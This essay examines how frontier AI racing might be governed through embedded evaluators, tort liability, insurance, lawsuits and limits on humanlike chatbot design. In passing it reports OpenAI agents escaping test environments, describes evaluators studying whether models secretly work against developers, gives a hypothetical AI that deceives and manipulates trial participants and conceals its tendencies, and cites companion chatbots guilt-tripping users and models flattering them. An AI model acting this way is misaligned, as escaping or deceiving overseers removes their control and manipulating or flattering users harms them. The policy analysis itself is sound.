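Embedded evaluators are the part of Amodei's plan that has progressed furthest. In September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as a company's own senior risk assessors and full control over what they write. They would let companies remove only a few kinds of sensitive information, and only for a limited time. They also want evaluators to have no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings.

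Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work inside the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, so Anthropic seems to have shifted its position somewhat in response to the public argument.

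OpenAI followed on 16 November, reaching agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that they get less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Most of the work covers selected questions over a fixed period. Apollo Research, for instance, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers.

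| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what internal risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its own findings, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can dispute this in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Findings that Anthropic approves |
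| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports, with confidential details removed. Apollo can use what staff tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some lessons, though most of the work is for OpenAI's own researchers |

The rule about staff could matter a great deal. If an employee told Apollo about a failure that left no other trace, OpenAI could keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but not what it was.

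Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The American Conservative instead describes this as Anthropic paying Accenture $1 billion. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, whereas it discussed a pilot with METR in which METR would use its own funds, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This appears to break the open letter's condition about other business. Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled how to fund such work and would prefer pooled or government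 money in the long run.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison holds for what evaluators can observe. An evaluator present during training can see how staff make decisions and handle warnings, which an outsider testing a finished model would miss.

The comparison with bank supervisors fails because AI evaluators have less power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the law requires banks to accept supervisors, under threat of heavy fines. An AI company chooses its evaluators and can stop inviting them. Karpf also expects evaluators who earn far less than the staff they work beside to start applying for the staff's jobs. He thinks a closer parallel is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of Enron, a large client, before Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by barring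 auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and by creating a board to oversee auditors, which AI evaluators don't have.

Unlike Arthur Andersen, METR loses no fee by publishing bad news, as long as it still covers its own costs. A company that expelled METR for doing so would also attract attention. This gives companies some reason to avoid misconduct, but a company can still decide to accept the consequences. Evaluators could also confirm that a company was keeping to an agreed speed of development, but the companies would first have to agree on one.

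### What the companies did from September to December

The leading AI companies were still bringing out new models within weeks of one another. Anthropic said in September that it would keep training and releasing its most advanced models while evaluators worked. It published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that month and had Claude Fable 5.2 in use by November. Google had Gemini 4 Argon by October. In November OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, from the line of models it had paused work on after the Hugging Face incident.

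In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped a secure test environment and that the company was pausing training for a second time. OpenAI also postponed selling shares to the public until at least 2027, citing its safety work, though The American Conservative suspects that the company's growing losses were the bigger reason.

OpenAI decided on these pauses alone after losing control of its own agents, which is a good reason to stop whatever rivals do. The pauses are therefore not evidence that the companies were cooperating. The companies may still have slowed down despite the releases, since they might have moved even faster without the debate over pacing. Outsiders cannot tell, because no company has published a planned speed to compare with its actual progress.

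By early December 2026 the companies had not announced any common limit on speed, compute or the use of AI to improve AI. They had agreed to hold meetings and admit evaluators, but neither step removes the advantage of moving faster than rivals.

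## Liability for harm caused by AI

A law that makes AI developers pay for the harm they cause reduces their gain from racing. It needs no agreement between competitors, so it raises no antitrust problem, and no official has to decide how fast development should go. Developers take more care when they expect victims to sue and courts to award damages.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

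Most of these claims fall under tort law, which lets people sue over wrongs other than broken contracts. Tort law already covers at least some harms caused by AI, so *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes it as America's default way of governing frontier developers.

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and so causes harm. Economists usually call a precaution reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability). Under negligence law, a developer that takes every reasonable precaution owes nothing, even if its model still causes great damage.

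Courts also take a narrow view of what care involves. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil points out that after a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. He expects courts to ask whether an AI developer ran the usual safety tests, but rarely whether it should have built the model at all.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Because the company must pay even for harm that care would not have prevented, it has a reason to consider whether the activity is worth doing.

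Product liability makes sellers pay for injuries from defective products. The victim has to prove that the product was defective, but not that the seller was careless. In the United States, however, someone who sues over a product's design usually has to show that a safer design was feasible, which brings the rule close to negligence.

### What a precaution is worth to a developer

Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $0.4 billion would cut that chance to 1 per cent. The precaution prevents $1 billion of expected harm. A strictly liable developer that can pay the full $100 billion will take the precaution.

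A developer with $30 billion in assets can't lose more than that in damages. If a precaution would save it only 1 per cent of that amount, or $0.3 billion, and would cost more, the developer will go without it. Such a developer is judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay the full damages it could owe, so the threat of damages doesn't fully deter it.

Competition can have the same effect on a rich developer. If the precaution delays the model and a faster rival takes $0.7 billion of sales, the precaution's total cost rises to $1.1 billion. Even a developer that would have to pay for all the harm would not spend $1.1 billion to save $1 billion.

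Liability still gives developers a shared interest in taking the precaution. Suppose two identical developers face this choice, and one that skips the precaution wins $0.7 billion of sales from one that takes it. If neither is liable, the game is a deadlock, in which both prefer that neither takes the precaution because the harm falls on other people. Full liability turns it into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains $0.1 billion by skipping the precaution whatever the other does, but both would be $0.6 billion better off if both took it. If damages exceeded the actual harm by more than a tenth, taking the precaution would be the better choice for each.

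Negligence law can do better than strict liability in this example if the court knows about the precaution. A developer that skips the precaution has a 2 per cent chance of paying damages, while one that takes it owes nothing. The developer with $30 billion in assets would avoid $0.6 billion in expected damages, so it takes the precaution.

| Developer's situation | Rule | Damages saved ($ billion) | Cost of precaution ($ billion) | Takes it? |
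|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full | Strict liability | 1.0 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Has $30 billion | Strict liability | 0.3 | 0.4 | No |
| Can pay in full, faster rival | Strict liability | 1.0 | 1.1 | No |
| Has $30 billion | Negligence | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Can pay in full, faster rival | Negligence | 2.0 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Has $30 billion, faster rival | Negligence | 0.6 | 1.1 | No |

The advantage of negligence depends on judges knowing what a careful developer would have done. A court that doesn't know about a precaution will not find a developer negligent for omitting it. Anthropic told California lawmakers in 2024 that best practices in AI safety were still a subject of original research.

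These figures also assume that victims always win. If victims can prove their case less than 40 per cent of the time, a strictly liable developer skips the precaution even if it is rich and has no rival.

### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil makes the fullest case for relying on liability. He starts from the problem that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and once damages are large enough to bankrupt a developer, liability gives it no financial reason to prevent even greater harm.

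He therefore wants courts to treat advanced AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity and apply strict liability. He would also require developers to carry insurance, with more cover required as their models gain dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. His most unusual idea is to use punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, to charge developers for catastrophes that nearly happened.

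Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, fails to recruit enough people honestly, and manipulates others into taking part. Some of those manipulated suffer severe side effects and sue. The harm is small enough to compensate, but the case reveals that the system deceives people in ways its developer did not intend. A more cunning system might have hidden this tendency until it could do far more damage. Weil would make the developer pay for the injuries and for the risk of catastrophe it took by releasing such a system.

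The scheme works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose the most a developer and its insurers can pay for one event is $20 billion. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover a catastrophe costing $20 trillion, but with ten they could cover only $200 billion. For comparison, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

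Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without preventing a catastrophe. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledged this danger. He would set the highest punitive damages for the small harms whose prevention would also do the most to prevent a catastrophe. To judge which harms those are, courts would need a good theory of how AI systems fail.

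American courts may be unwilling to punish a company for harm that did not happen. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, a jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages. In 2008 the Court cut this to about $500 million, the same as the compensation. But in 1993 the Court upheld punitive damages of 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused a much larger loss. That decision gives Weil's proposal some support, although his proposal would require far larger awards.

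Under strict liability, a victim also has to prove which system caused the harm, though not that anyone was careless. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026), Geistfeld reports that many scholars favour strict liability because AI is too opaque for victims to prove negligence or a defect, but objects that their argument leaves out the cost of insurance. Some harms have no traceable cause. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil gives the example of a developer that publishes details of its methods, which helps weaker companies catch up and pushes the leaders to hurry. If a leader then causes an accident, its victims can't sue the developer that published the details.

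Another worry is that heavy damages would stop useful innovation. Weil replies that liability slows a project only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, which is when society should want it to slow down. But developers do not collect all the benefits of their work, since a medical discovery also helps people who never pay the company. A developer that has to pay for all the harm will therefore abandon some worthwhile projects. The same argument could be used to excuse almost any polluter, so it is a better reason to subsidise useful research than to exempt developers from damages.

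In a debate that Weil recounts in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. Weil disagrees because he thinks developers know better than regulators which precautions are worth taking. He concedes that liability gives companies too little reason to do safety research, since their competitors can use the results for free.

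### Insurers and the nuclear precedent

Compulsory insurance addresses part of the judgment-proof problem. Suppose the developer with $30 billion must buy cover for the first $20 billion of harm, and its own assets are at stake only above that. If the insurer charges the expected loss and notices the precaution, the premium falls by $0.2 billion. The developer's expected loss from its own assets also falls by $0.3 billion. The precaution is then worth $0.5 billion to the developer, so it spends the $0.4 billion needed. It still would not do so if it faced the faster rival.

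Weil argues that insurers would also make better inspectors than auditors whom the developers choose and pay, because an insurer that is too lenient has to pay the claims, whereas a lenient auditor keeps its client. The embedded evaluators of 2026 do not bear this financial risk. Weil points to American car insurers, which fund an institute that tests how well cars avoid pedestrians. The insurance policies he proposes would last a year, and a major new training run would trigger a fresh assessment.

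Insurers compete too, and some have underpriced risks to win customers. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) therefore recommends a single specialised insurer that covers only catastrophic risks, preferably one that the developers own jointly. He would forbid developers from insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which is a reason to discount his optimism about insurers somewhat.

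He puts the limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion for one company. At the time, he thought Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much, while smaller developers probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic have since grown much larger, so a $20 billion judgment is now less likely to exceed what they can pay. But no company could pay for a disaster on the scale of a pandemic.

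The usual precedent for such large risks is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to get private companies to build nuclear power stations. Each operator buys private insurance, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, up to a limit. The law caps the industry's liability at the total of these two layers, roughly $16 billion.

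In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) calls for similar rules for AI. Weil rejects the cap because he thinks it makes sense for compensating victims but not for preventing catastrophes.

| | Price-Anderson Act | Trout's plan for AI | Weil's plan for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must victims prove carelessness? | Not after a serious accident | No | No |
| Who pays? | The operator, then all operators | The developer alone | The developer, possibly with others |
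| Is there a cap? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is insurance compulsory? | Yes | Yes | Yes, rising with dangerous capabilities |
| Extra charge for a near miss? | No | No | Punitive damages |

The effect of a liability cap depends on how rich the developer is. A cap of $30 billion doesn't affect the developer with $30 billion, because it could never have paid more. But a cap of $20 billion would cut the value of the precaution to the fully solvent developer from $1 billion to $0.2 billion, so that developer would stop taking the precaution. The richest AI developers would therefore gain the most if AI law copied this part of the nuclear law.

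The shared payments are a better model. A proposal in Lawfare would make all frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them can't pay. Suppose three developers have $30 billion each. The precaution still saves the first developer only $0.3 billion, but it also saves each of the others $0.3 billion. The other two would therefore have good reason to inspect the first developer, press it to be careful, or help pay for the precaution. Competitors would need legal permission to do this, because agreeing on how carefully each should work could violate antitrust law.

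*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) suggests catastrophe bonds for losses beyond what insurers can cover. Investors put up money in advance and earn interest on it, but lose some or all of their investment if a specified disaster happens. This would bring in more capital than insurers have, though nobody could raise enough to cover the worst cases.

### Models of liability under competition

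Who suffers the harm partly determines whether competition between developers undermines liability. Trout's review of economic research finds that competition sometimes makes products safer, because companies selling similar products try to win customers with better safety. But when more companies share a market, each has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of safety research. Customers put little pressure on companies to prevent harm to strangers, so having to pay damages matters more when an AI agent attacks another company than when a chatbot gives its user bad advice.

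*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models liability for ordinary errors. One company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The businesses bear the cost when it gives bad advice, so they will pay more for a safer model. Competition makes them invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little, because bargaining over its fee gives it only part of the benefit. Making the supplier liable instead leads to a similar outcome in this model. A legal minimum for safety raises investment, but a strict one cuts profits and could drive the supplier out of the market.

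Catastrophes are harder to deter. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Tan models two rivals that each decide when to deploy a powerful AI system. Whoever deploys first takes the whole prize, but a disaster would hurt both equally. If a developer waits, its rival deploys and exposes it to the same danger. The size of the disaster therefore doesn't affect whether a developer prefers to go first or second.

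Suppose deployment costs 1, the system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each of two developers 50. Each developer will rush to deploy once the prize is worth more than about 1.1. But the first to deploy can expect to lose unless the prize exceeds 6.7, and the two together can expect to lose unless it exceeds 12.2. Tan calls the range in which developers deploy at an expected loss to themselves, here about 1.1 to 6.7, the "suicide region".

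Liability helps because only the first to deploy has to pay it. A liability of 20 raises the threshold from 1.1 to 3.3, and a liability of 100, twice each side's loss from the disaster, raises it to the socially best level of 12.2. Tan accepts that no developer could pay twice the cost of global ruin. He wants developers to hand over a large deposit before deploying and to lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm follows. A court could then enforce the penalty before a disaster. The deposit is therefore more like a penalty for operating without a licence than like damages. Tan's formula does not quite fit this scheme, because under the formula the developer pays only when the system proves unsafe.

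Tan also concedes that a developer expecting total dominance might rationally give up its deposit, so he proposes combining the deposit with a rule that winners share their prize. His result depends on the assumption that a rival will deploy if the developer waits. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, by contrast, each firm can slow down in response to the other, and greater danger makes restraint easier. Liability is therefore most necessary when developers believe that their rivals can't be stopped, but it is also least likely to be enough in that case.

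### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which takes effect on 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products regardless of fault. It extends the rules to AI and other software and allows compensation for psychological harm, according to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025). Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that an official correction moved the cutoff slightly earlier, so the directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December. Older products stay under the old rules, but a substantial update can bring them under the new ones, as Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes. This could matter a great deal for AI companies, which update their models often.

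The directive makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and explain it clearly. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, and the company then has to show otherwise.

Companies have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when they released the product. This could leave a large gap in liability for AI, because developers often don't know what a new model will do. Member states may narrow or remove the defence, and Finland does not allow it. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a company like Hugging Face could not use it to claim for an attack by escaped agents.

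Every member state has to write the directive into its own law. Reed Smith found in late summer 2026 that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished.

A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove negligence involving AI. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Claims outside product liability therefore remain mostly a matter for national law, as Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* explains.

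American tort law is mainly state law. California has barred developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue under federal law. The FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors. Weil wants to amend it to require insurance.

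Some lawmakers would rather shield developers from liability. A California bill, SB 813, would have protected companies from tort claims if they met the standards of an approved private body. It failed in 2026. Connecticut passed a milder law under which certification helps a company in court but does not fully protect it. Weil objects that a developer offered a shield will do whatever earns it and ignore other cheap ways to reduce risk.

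Congress has also considered overriding state laws on AI. In July 2025 it rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing them. When the idea returned that November, 36 attorneys general opposed it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A federal law that overrode state tort claims without replacing them would remove the main source of liability for American developers.

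### Deaths, escaped agents and a request to stop

The first major test was Megan Garcia's 2024 lawsuit against Google and Character.AI, whose chatbot played characters. She sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead and treated the app as a product for her claims about its design. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no verdict.

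Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI denies responsibility and blames his misuse of the product. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* still listed the case among the lawsuits facing the company, along with several claims that ChatGPT had helped or encouraged killers.

In October 2026, OpenAI was sued for negligence and product liability by the family of another teenager and by two adults who say that ChatGPT made them psychotic, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). The same month, the parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, sued over ChatGPT's advice, which allegedly led her to stop taking her medication. They argue that OpenAI could have built a safer product, because its published rules for its models firmly forbid copying copyrighted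 text but treat medical advice less strictly, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports. If this argument succeeds, other companies may publish less about how they design their models.

These cases involve harm to users, which is far from the catastrophes that worry Weil. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, filed on 16 November 2026, comes closer. The state claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law. It also says OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major developer had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

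IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that California wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents once each against the two named OpenAI companies, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently. Under Weil's approach, the court would instead estimate how likely such an escape was to become a disaster. A 1 per cent chance of $300 billion in damage would justify a charge of $3 billion.

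The other remedies California seeks could cost OpenAI more. The state wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and to take away profits from its risky practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that at least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm to users, and that British Columbia has sued over a school shooting. No court had ruled on California's claims by early December.

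Four nonprofits asked for much more when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November under the same California law on unfair competition. Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that they want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model.

A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with AI's harms, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants*. That argument could succeed, because in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association. Persuading a judge to stop a whole industry before a trial will be much harder, and courts usually leave such decisions to legislatures.

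An order against all five companies would at least treat them alike. Florida has asked a judge to bar only OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that OpenAI responded by saying it had paused training its most capable models and calling for rules that apply to "the entire AI industry – not just one company". This position serves OpenAI's interests, but it is also correct about competition between developers, since an order against one gives its rivals time to get ahead.

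### Does liability change what companies do?

Companies sometimes respond to liability by avoiding the payment instead of preventing the harm. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) found that many small firms appeared in the most hazardous industries after American courts made companies pay more for slow-acting dangers such as toxic chemicals. A small firm has little to lose in a lawsuit. An AI company could likewise limit what it pays by putting its riskiest training in a subsidiary with few assets, unless the law made the parent company pay.

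There is good evidence from the oil industry that compulsory cover can help. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to show they could pay for damage. Under the rule, small producers caused much less environmental harm and pumped less, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. A similar rule for AI might make development safer by driving out weaker companies, an effect that critics of the large developers fear.

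After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Congress made tanker owners strictly liable up to a limit and required them to prove they could pay. Tanker spills in American waters then fell sharply, but the same law also required double hulls, so the fall can't be credited to liability alone.

In nuclear power, too, liability came with strict regulation. The shared payments gave each operator a stake in the others' conduct. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 then brought tougher government rules and showed operators that one company's failure could ruin them all. After the accident, they founded an institute that inspects and grades every plant. Weil thinks liability and regulation together almost entirely prevented new nuclear plants, although he also considers nuclear power very safe.

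Evidence from medicine shows that liability can lead to precautions that do little good. Active-duty American soldiers generally cannot sue over treatment in military hospitals, but their relatives can. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, found that these hospitals spent about 5 per cent less on inpatients who couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to their health. Anaesthesia is a more encouraging case. From the 1980s, American anaesthetists studied insurers' files on past claims to learn what had gone wrong, and better monitoring helped to reduce both deaths and premiums. AI insurers could collect similar records if developers had to report accidents to them.

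The evidence on how liability affects innovation is also mixed. Trout cites research showing that moderate liability can encourage new products, while very heavy liability discourages them.

AI developers have changed some products after being sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls the month after the Raines filed their lawsuit, and in February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o, the model behind many of the claims, from its consumer app. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for minors in late 2025. Lawmakers and journalists were also pressing the companies at the time, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the cause. OpenAI's pause in training after Florida's request is even weaker evidence that legal pressure changes what developers do, because OpenAI's agents had just escaped again.

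Trout reported in 2025 that existing insurance policies probably covered most small errors by AI, but that insurers were starting to exclude AI and already excluded many kinds of catastrophe. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic told American regulators in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Developers have nevertheless kept releasing more capable models. Judgment-proof companies would do this, but so would companies that sincerely thought the risk was small.

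### Where the courts cannot reach

Liability has a large advantage over a voluntary promise because it applies to everyone who sells in the same market. Mondaq's *Will the EU's New Product Liability Directive Result in an Expanded Definition* explains that, under the European directive, a victim may be able to claim from an importer or a company that stores and ships the product. An American or Chinese developer that sells in Europe therefore gains less by being careless than it would if only European companies had to pay.

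This works less well when the model is given away. A developer abroad can publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Victims can sue the developer in their own country, but they may never collect if it has no assets there. Weil suggests treaties under which each country's courts enforce the other's judgments. For such a treaty, the United States and China would have to trust each other's courts to set damages against their leading companies, which seems unlikely while both governments treat AI as a contest.

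Heavy liability in one country could also lead developers to move abroad or fall behind foreign rivals. Suppose the faster rival in the example is abroad and never pays damages. Raising damages by more than a tenth still gives the home developer enough reason to take the precaution, but $0.7 billion of sales then go to the rival, which takes no precaution. If the rival's model is just as dangerous to people at home, part of the gain in safety is lost.

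Governments are even harder to deter through liability. Sovereign immunity protects them from most lawsuits unless they consent, and Weil notes that officials care more about political consequences than about damages. Some contractors share this protection. The US Supreme Court held in 1988 that a company that builds military equipment to the government's precise specifications can escape liability for flaws in the design. A government project to build superintelligence might therefore face no liability, and a private developer could gain some of the same protection by working for the government.

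## Limits on making AI seem human

Courts award damages after someone has been hurt. Several governments have begun to forbid in advance some of the features at issue in lawsuits over chatbots, starting with those that make a program seem like a friend or lover. Companies compete over these features much as they compete over speed, but here they are trying to win users' time and affection.

### Persona, plain language and flattery

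Anthropomorphic design means features that lead users to treat an AI system as a person, such as claimed feelings, displays of affection or a persona (a character with a stable name, manner and history). Using ordinary language does not by itself make a design anthropomorphic, since a bank's chatbot can answer in fluent English without claiming to be happy that the customer came back. California's legal definition of a companion chatbot likewise covers only systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations.

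Chinese law draws a similar line. *当AI成为“陪伴者”*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, treats these as signs of a companion: a stable persona, a relationship that continues across conversations, emotional support, and a business that earns more as the user grows attached. It says an "office assistant" that remembers an employee's moods and expresses feelings of its own may count as a companion, whatever its maker calls it.

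Flattery is a separate fault from seeming human. A program can praise every business plan without pretending to be anyone, and a fictional character can tell its user that he is wrong. In practice, training tends to produce both faults together. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, retrained five language models to sound warmer and then tested them on facts and medical questions. The warm versions gave wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often on average, and about 12 points more often when the user mentioned being sad. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Models retrained to sound colder did not get noticeably worse, so the warmth itself seems to have caused the decline.

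### The cost of a colder product

In the two-developer game, a careful developer leaves these features out and a racing developer keeps them. The original numbers fit if warmth only moves users between companies, because when both companies keep the features, neither gains users from the other and both attract lawsuits and distrust.

Warmth may also make people use chatbots for longer and pay more in total. If each company gets 12 instead of 6 when both keep the features, the game is a deadlock, and the companies have no reason to want a limit because the loss falls on users and their families. The penalty needed to make restraint the best choice, whatever a rival does, rises from 4 to 8. A penalty of 6 would produce a stag hunt.

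Companion apps are probably in a deadlock, because they sell the relationship itself. The Shanghai company MiniMax earned more than 60 per cent of its 2024 income from two such apps, Talkie and its Chinese version Xingye (Singh, 2026, *Apple removes Chinese AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns*). General assistants are harder to classify, because many of their customers pay for accurate work.

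Some companion apps use emotional pressure to keep users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In more than a third, the chatbot replied by guilt-tripping the user, acting needy or hinting at something the user would miss. In experiments, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People often stayed out of curiosity or anger, and the cruder tactics made them more inclined to quit the app for good, so a company that measures only minutes of use may overestimate what it gains.

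Users also like flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' conduct about 49 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with about 2,400 participants, a flattering model made people more certain that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to make amends, but they trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

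OpenAI ran into this preference in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and some mourned the old one as a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and then made GPT-5 "warmer". *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest and found that some people had built their work around GPT-4o, others had become attached to it, and both groups resented having no choice.

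When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from the app again in February 2026, it said that only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing it each day. The protests were loud again, but this time the company did not give in. A large developer can apparently survive losing its most attached users, whereas a company that sells only companionship depends on them.

### What trials show about attachment

In the largest early trial, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation.

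Being assigned voice or text, or personal or free conversation, made only modest differences. Voice users seemed somewhat less lonely and dependent than text users, but this advantage faded among heavy users. People assigned personal conversation were slightly lonelier and less dependent than those assigned free conversation. Most clearly, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all does harm.

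Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effects of anthropomorphic design in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, and tested the versions in trials with 3,532 people. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most appealing and produced the most attachment. A month of regular use had no detectable benefit for participants' mental or social wellbeing, but it did change their beliefs about whether AI is conscious. A company that tuned its model for appeal would therefore end up with a version that increases users' attachment without detectably improving their wellbeing.

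*Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot in reducing loneliness over time?* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which nearly 300 first-year university students spent two weeks either texting a student they didn't know, texting a supportive chatbot or writing a short daily journal. Only those who texted another student became clearly less lonely.

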